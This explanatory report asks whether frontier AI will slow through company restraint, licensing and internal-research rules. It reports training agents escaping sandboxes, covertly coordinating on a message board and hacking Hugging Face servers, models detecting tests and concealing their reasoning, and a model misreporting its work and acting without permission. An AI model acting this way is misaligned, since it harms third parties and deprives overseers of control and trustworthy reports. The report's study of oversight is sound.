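# Will frontier AI development slow down? The path through company restraint, licensing and controls on internal research

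## The question and the events behind it

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A few companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the work was moving too fast. Whether it should slow down became a political argument, which is separate from the question of whether it will.

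One possible answer is that development will slow without any agreement to slow it. Companies would first hold back for their own safety reasons. Governments would then begin to license the most advanced models, and eventually extend the rules to companies' internal research with models the public may never see. "Slowdown" here means that the best AI capabilities improve more slowly than they otherwise would have. A slowdown is de facto if it results from separate company decisions and national rules, without an agreement among developers or states.

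No one seems to have published all three stages as a single forecast, so the argument has to combine parts that different people have defended separately. The closest published argument is Leicht's in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, that very fast progress slows itself down. He argues that companies that grow too quickly lose the culture that made them inventive, that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research, and that the public turns against a technology that abruptly disrupts people's lives. In his account the slowdown comes from strain and backlash, whereas the three-stage forecast relies on safety decisions and law. Leicht also concedes that readers who expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically may not find his model persuasive, and by the summer of 2026 people inside the companies were reporting that kind of speed-up.

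Much of the other writing on the subject recommends a slowdown rather than predicting one, so it is weak evidence that one will happen. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, was a prediction, but the group said on a Lawfare podcast that the successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "is not a prediction, it's a recommendation". It is deliberately a little optimistic about what governments choose to do.

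### Five premises

Broken into its parts, the forecast needs five things to be true:

1. Single companies hold back for safety reasons. They delay training, hold up releases or limit what their own staff may do with a new model.
2. Governments license frontier models, so that a developer may not release, use or train such a model until an authority has approved it.
3. Rules reach the research inside companies, including the use of new models to build later ones.
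4. Together these measures slow the frontier by an amount that shows up in measurements.
5. Rivals do not cancel the effect, whether they are foreign companies or developers who publish their models for anyone to run.

The first three can come true without anyone wanting a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts demanding safety before a specific development as a way of slowing AI, because the demand implies slower progress even when that isn't its aim. For example, a company that waits for better security slows itself a little, even if it doesn't call the decision a slowdown.

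The absence of an agreement matters because most people in the field think a slowdown requires one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* sets out the usual reasoning that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks losing commercially and strategically. The standard remedy is a pact with outside verification. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call from a group of New York legislators for such a pact, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could check.

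Such pacts are hard to make. A Lawfare article on antitrust law argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. States would also have to verify that the other side complies. If a slowdown requires a pact, it is at most as likely as the pact itself.

The forecast avoids that ceiling because one company can delay its own training run, and one government can license models within its own borders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate alone and lose less of its lead than many people assume. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both. Separate decisions do not bind rivals as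 a pact would, so the forecast depends heavily on the fifth premise.

### How a frontier model comes about

Development begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities.

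Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or editing a document, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Many of these attempts involve agents, which are copies of the model that use software tools to carry out long series of actions. Developers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can access. If a model gets a high score by cheating, training makes it more likely to cheat again, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

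The next step is internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model inside the company. Staff test the model and use it for coding and research, often well before any customer has access. Release is the last step, and some models are never released. The steps can also overlap, because a company can use an early version internally while training continues.

Company restraint can apply at any of these points. Anthropic, for instance, later postponed a pretraining run, and OpenAI paused some of its RL training. Licensing applies most naturally at release, although an authority could also require approval before training starts. Rules on internal research apply between those two points. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward principles for legislation in November 2026. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they include risk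 assessments when training begins and when internal use begins, and a waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors.

What a rule can slow depends on which stage of AI development it covers. ChinaTalk points out that making companies hold finished models back for longer delays customers' access but does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the research continues. A rule aimed at pretraining can also fail to slow that growth. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that frontier AI laws largely assume that bigger pretraining runs are the path to more capable models, while companies have turned to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A strict licensing law could therefore leave capabilities inside the companies growing almost as fast as before.

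### AI that builds AI

Companies' internal work matters more once AI does part of it. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Neither claim directly measures the rate of progress, because writing code is only part of research and experiments still have to wait for computing power, however quickly a model writes the program.

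The concern is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so each round goes faster than the last. In its full form, AI systems build their own more capable successors with no human involvement. Companies have not claimed to have reached that point, but 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that one Anthropic co-founder thinks it could happen as soon as 2027.

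The speed of AI development affects safety because checking models takes time. Alignment means making a model's goals and behavior match what its developers intend, and faults in it may show only after the model has gained more autonomy or capability. If the next generation arrives before researchers understand the present one, they hand the work of building AI to a system they have not finished examining. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that it is "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that is not clearly aligned.

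Safety testing is also getting harder, because good behavior in a test is poor evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect this around half the time in safety tests. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading.

### The attack on Hugging Face

All of this was already familiar in theory when, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest company account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI had begun RL training on several research models that it did not intend to release. It had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but the agents found ways to get both. They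 used an internal service that supplied software packages as a message board, where they left notes for one another. The first note, on May 12, was a request for a missing file.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. They resumed the cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

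ExploitGym, the test at the center of the affair, requires an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began to search outside services for solutions, and over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the target was probably unauthorized. The attack was pointless even as a way to cheat, because most agents already had the answer they needed. They believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

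Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company announced its part in the intrusion on July 21. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that keeping safeguards ahead of the risks would include pacing capabilities when necessary.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew a harsher lesson from OpenAI's technical report, namely that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Outside investigators could not settle whether it had. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only July 7 to 13, according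 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent account therefore covers the attack, but the public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about the missed signs in May and June.

The most important detail for the forecast is that a research model OpenAI had never planned to release drove the main intrusion. A license that applied only at release would not have covered that model, so the attack is a much stronger argument for rules on internal research than for rules on products.

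In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer noted in August that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked real organizations. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, also mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

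### The letter and the essay

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list captured that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Gottheimer counted more than 1,300 a week later. Nolan names among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

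The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that time. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites intense pressure on every company and country not to slow unilaterally. The signatories also wanted different things. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Even if such a slowdown fully succeeded, it could look like acceleration to outsiders.

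Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

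His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check its safety practices from inside the company. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government help with the legal obstacles. Lastly, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The last two steps are agreements, so the essay is mostly a case for a route that the forecast doesn't rely on. His November sequel proposes national legislation, which is closer to the forecast.

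Three years earlier, in 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No pause followed. Amodei thinks the proposal "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He argues that models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers to come. Current models, in his view, have the faults that researchers need to study, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument explains why a delay might be more useful now, but it does not show that the pressures that defeated the 2023 proposal have weakened.

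Rivals quickly voiced support. By September 16, Huamani and Chan (2026) had reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Musk had all said that AI development needs to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has taken a milder position. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* cites him as saying that a slightly slower pace might be better, and lists him among leaders who would want a slower pace if companies could coordinate it.

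Such statements are easy to make, and some listeners discounted them. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory third-party audits in several states. The Trump administration did not want a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month.

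## What would count as a slowdown

Bessent ruled out a pause, which Amodei had not asked for. In his November essay, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He argued that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

A pause is a complete stop to a stated activity, such as one training run, for a fixed time or until the developer meets some condition. Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate. Daniel Eth, an AI safety writer quoted by thezvi, compares a pause to braking and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a stated level of capability. In a release delay, the developer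 only postpones outsiders' access to a model.

Companies or governments can pause, pace or delay releases without producing a slowdown. In September it was hard to say what the companies were promising. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of those backing Amodei had named a model that would be delayed. Anthropic has since postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

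### Five things that can happen separately

People say that AI is slowing down when a company delays a release or pauses a training run, or when growth in computing power, capabilities or customer adoption slows. For the forecast, only slower growth in capabilities counts as a slowdown.

Release delays often don't affect the frontier. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety testing, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. The model came out on August 5. It scored 140.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The record at the time was about seven points higher. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and raised the record to 150.

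A partial pause in training can also fail to slow progress. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, yet METR later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025.

Capability can also keep rising quickly when growth in computing power slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to get new computing power running. On current trends a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to around 2035. This delay applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, and developers may still enlarge individual training runs about fivefold each year. Software is also improving, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that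 the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

Business adoption is a poor guide to whether frontier development has slowed. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS for *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so they would keep adopting AI even if new frontier models stopped coming. Public impressions are also a poor guide. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) noted that much of the discussion in 2025 was about whether progress was slowing, in a year when the length of software tasks that the best tested model could complete half the time grew from 41 minutes to almost three hours. Most of the gains were in coding agents, which most people never used.

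Some supporters of pacing want only one of the five. An essay in Observer argues that research and investment in computing power should continue unchanged, while developers should be more careful about when they release a model broadly, much as drug companies experiment freely but need approval to sell.

### Slower than what?

Nobody gets to observe how fast capabilities would have improved without restraint. This is the baseline problem, and it can mislead in both directions.

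Suppose the frontier has been rising by 15 ECI points a year, and that AI help with research would have doubled this to 30. If safety measures hold the rate to 22, progress is faster than before but more than a quarter slower than it would have been without them. People looking at new models would see an acceleration even though the measures had worked.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a slowdown to safety measures when it would have happened anyway. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the fast progress since 2024 would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can increase a small reinforcement learning budget very quickly, but a large one can't grow much faster than their total supply of chips. If the forecast is right, a simple comparison with the recent trend would show a slowdown that no company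 or government had chosen.

Even the recent trend depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it describes its estimates for models from before 2023 as very uncertain. A return to 8 points a year would cut today's rate almost in half, but it would only restore the pace of the period when GPT-4 came out, which few people at the time considered slow.

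### What the measures can detect

The ECI is the best public measure of the frontier as a whole. Epoch uses the results of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then gives each model a single score. Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other scores are useful only for comparing models. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 points a year since April 2024 in Epoch's longer series.

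Scores such as 162.48 make the index look much more precise than it is. Epoch's 90% interval often extends about three points either side of the score. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. Claude Fable 5 rose from the 161 that ProPakistani reported in June to 162.5 in Epoch's later table, and GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 160 to 161.7. Claude Opus 5 rose to 161.6 from the 159 that the newsletter Smol AI gave when the model launched. Gemini 3 Pro fell by about a point.

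The record also rises unevenly, because it changes only when somebody releases a better model. On December 16, 2025, it was 18.4 points higher than a year earlier, but by April 22, 2026, the 12-month gain had fallen to 11.5 points. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gain rose to 14.7 points. These changes had nothing to do with restraint, so a trend fitted through many models is a better way to look for a slowdown than subtracting last year's record from this year's.

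Stricter safeguards can lower a model's published scores even when the underlying model is as capable as before. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to send certain requests to an older model or leave them unanswered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model was used on roughly 8% of the tasks run by one evaluator, Artificial Analysis. Outsiders could not test the restricted Claude Mythos 5 at all.

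METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. But the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, which was no better than older models. METR had few long tasks to test with, and the upper end of its range for that model was more than 20 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the test can show only that its horizon is at least that long, so it would miss a slowdown or an acceleration beyond that point. Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. METR's first estimate implied growth of about 3.3 times a year, while *METR Time Horizons* calculated about tenfold a year from the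 revised set.

Anyone can check release dates. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a slowdown defined entirely by them, in which each developer leaves a minimum gap between frontier releases and lengthens it by, say, two weeks each time. But release dates don't show what a company is running internally or why a model is late. In November 2024 Anthropic had no date for Claude Opus 3.5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked this to industry-wide delays and disappointing results. On Epoch's figures, the frontier had by then already been advancing faster for several months.

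Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, is the most physical of the measures, but it is the least directly tied to capabilities, which are what matter. Capabilities can also rise through better software or the longer reasoning that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes.

### The latest readings

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, provides the most informative measurement since September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked with the company from August 12 to October 29 and saw results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence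 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

No slowdown is visible at Anthropic, and the best estimate is a large acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

There are good reasons to treat the number with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and METR thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that they worked around 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

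The result also doesn't carry over directly to the whole frontier, because part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, the Epoch score of its best public model rose by 15.6 points, while the highest score by any company's model rose by 12.5. Epoch's series, which includes models into August, still fits a straight line rising 14 points a year.

These readings differ partly because of what outsiders can see. As thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate had barely changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a comment reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that most research happens inside the companies,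 so outsiders struggle to tell how fast it is going. If companies become more cautious about releases, progress in public models will seem to slow even if research continues at the same pace or faster.

METR's study was also badly timed for detecting restraint. It averaged over a whole year, so a few weeks of paused training would barely change the result, and it ended before Anthropic postponed its pretraining run.

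### What six weeks is worth

At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points. Refitting the index has moved individual scores by about 1 to 2.6 points, and the interval around each score is wider still. The index therefore could not show a single six-week delay at the leading company, even if the delay worked as intended.

A delay too short for outsiders to measure may still matter a great deal to the company, because it can use up much of its lead. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

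A single six-week delay makes every later model six weeks late but doesn't change the gaps between models, so the later rate of progress stays the same. The rate falls only if the delay recurs. If a developer normally takes 26 weeks per generation and adds six weeks to each one, its pace falls to 26/32 of what it was, a drop of 19%. At the frontier, that would cut progress from 15 points a year to about 12.2. The shortfall would be 2.8 points after one year, roughly the margin of error for a single model, and 5.6 points after two years, when it should be fairly easy to see.

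This assumes that each generation brings the same improvement however long it takes. Researchers can keep finding better methods while a large run waits, so the next model may recover some of the lost time. AI R&D automation has the opposite effect. If a new model speeds up work on its successor, holding it back for six weeks also delays that help, and the loss may compound. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

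### Hard cases

Anthropic has postponed one large pretraining run but is continuing smaller research, including reinforcement learning on its existing models. Whether this pause also counts as a slowdown depends on how much later the company reaches a given level of capability than it otherwise would have. That delay could be six weeks, or much less if other methods make up for the missing run. It could also be longer, because Anthropic is moving over 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work.

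A company that withholds a model from the public but uses it internally has delayed a release without slowing capabilities. The three recent models behind METR's findings were all unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October, as The Indian Express explained in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra should count toward a slowdown only to the extent that OpenAI also restricted its own use of the model or the training of its successors.

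The frontier is the best that any developer has reached, so a company in second place can stop altogether without slowing it, at least until rivals would have built on its work. Even the leader's restraint may have little effect. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5 in June, the highest public score would have stayed at GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 instead of rising to 162.5, a difference that is less than three weeks of progress and smaller than the uncertainty in either score. One company's restraint can slow the frontier only if that company is well ahead or its close rivals also hold back.

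### Safety or scarcity

Shortages of electricity, chips or money could also slow the frontier, and a company short of any of them has an obvious incentive to describe the slowdown as caution. Mikhailov pointed out that developers spend billions of dollars on training while most business customers don't come close to using what the advanced models can do. Selling existing models is more profitable, which is attractive to a company preparing to list its shares. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, expects developers to settle on whatever pace the market can absorb. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's idea that progress is also naturally slowed because products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve, and collecting those failures takes time.

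The most useful evidence of whether a company has delayed for safety or because it is short of chips is what happens to its resources. A company that delays for safety moves the chips and staff it could have used to other work, while a company short of chips has nothing to move. Longer waits for power and equipment should also slow developers gradually across the industry, including those with no interest in restraint, whereas a safety delay usually begins on a particular date at one company and ends when that company meets its own conditions.

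METR's study found no major limits in computing power, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. If Anthropic slows in that time, such limits are a less likely explanation. But METR was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Many delays will have mixed causes. A fair test is whether the delay would have happened without the safety concern, with everything else the same. If a training run would have waited just as long for a new data center, the safety decision did not delay it, even if the decision was sincere.

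### A threshold

A workable definition of a slowdown is that frontier AI improves at least a fifth more slowly than it otherwise would have for at least 12 months. Safety decisions or binding rules must cause most of the reduction, and the frontier must include models that developers use only internally.

The choice of a fifth is a judgment. It amounts to losing about ten weeks of progress in a year, or three ECI points at the recent rate, which is about the smallest effect that the index could hope to detect. A developer with 26-week generations would reach it by adding six and a half weeks to every one of them. The observed rate that meets the threshold depends on the baseline:

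| What would have happened without restraint | Rate without restraint (ECI points a year) | Rate that would count as a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from reinforcement learning level off (illustrative) | 10 | 8 or less |
| The recent trend continues | 15 | 12 or less |
| AI help with research doubles the pace | 30 | 24 or less |

A rate of 15 points next year would therefore mean no slowdown if the recent trend would otherwise have continued, but a very large one if the pace would otherwise have doubled. The public index can't be used to determine which baseline is right. Studies with access to internal data, like METR's, could narrow the range, especially if they covered several companies and compared those that held back with those that did not. A public rate below 12 would be a strong sign of a slowdown only if such studies found that progress in unreleased models had slowed too.

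## Restraint by single companies

The forecast's first premise is that single companies hold back for safety reasons. By December 2026, two clearly had. OpenAI had twice paused some of its most advanced training and had scrapped a finished model, and Anthropic had postponed the start of its next one. It is much less clear how much progress the companies gave up, or how outsiders could tell.

A company can restrain its own development by promising to stop, or to add safeguards, once a model reaches a stated level of capability. It can also pause training, withhold a finished model from some or all customers, set a waiting period before using a new model to help improve its successors, or move staff and computing power to safety work.

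### Promises made in advance

In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 in favor of more flexible responses. One executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

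This was a large step back in Anthropic's written policy, but the policy turned out to be a poor guide to what the company did. By October, Anthropic had decided to delay its next pretraining run, apparently without any rule that forced it to.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, still has a clause about stopping development. Its higher cybersecurity threshold, Critical, covers a model that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human involvement. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that when a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. The rules also require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

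OpenAI concluded on August 7 that its Astra model might have such abilities, and on September 1 it formally placed the model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By mid-November it had released three more models at the same level. The framework allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, reaching the Critical level has mostly meant tighter restrictions on the product. Those restrictions also hinder permitted security work, and OpenAI acknowledges that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, are less useful for it than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

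The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. Both companies' written commitments now depend partly on what competitors do.

Altman thinks frameworks of this kind are outdated, because they mostly cover the release of finished models and little of what happens during development. In September he said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any frontier RL run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully, as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Writing one for every such run could slow OpenAI more than a single pause would, although OpenAI itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

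On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a statement called "People must remain in control of the future". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* sets out the statement's two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would probably base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it considers its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

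Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future. So far the statement hasn't delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is mostly an attack on Anthropic, points out that the statement contains no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. The statement's most useful part may be its promise to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, which could eventually help outsiders see whether the company is slowing down.

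### OpenAI's pauses

Before the Hugging Face attack was public knowledge, OpenAI suspended access to a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published the post on July 20, the day before it admitted its part in the attack.

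The attack led to a larger pause. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune (2026), but the largest planned RL runs stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* added that many other workloads would wait until OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments, with safety and alignment work moving first. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

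PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as writing, "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." Brockman said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and redirected the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Short pauses also became part of OpenAI's routine. The company now requires monitoring for all RL training and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By OpenAI's account, people decide whether to pause, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic.

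The new controls did not prevent another escape. On September 20 an agent exploited a configuration error in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped RL training and internal inference for its frontier models. This was the broadest pause of the year, because stopping internal inference kept staff from using the models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that both activities resumed on October 1. OpenAI explained the pause publicly about three weeks later, in late October.

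During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. After the Hugging Face attack, it had cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but had kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some of the flaws let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

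OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training without any internet access, and it intends to keep it that way until it has adequate safeguards. If agents learn some tasks less well without the live web, this restriction may set OpenAI back more than the 11-day pause did. The search for flaws used a vast amount of computing power, so a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the September pause. The pause is one of the clearest cases of a delay for safety reasons. Altman and Brockman later wrote that it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, though they did not say how large.

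### The Astra model that never came out

In late September OpenAI also abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

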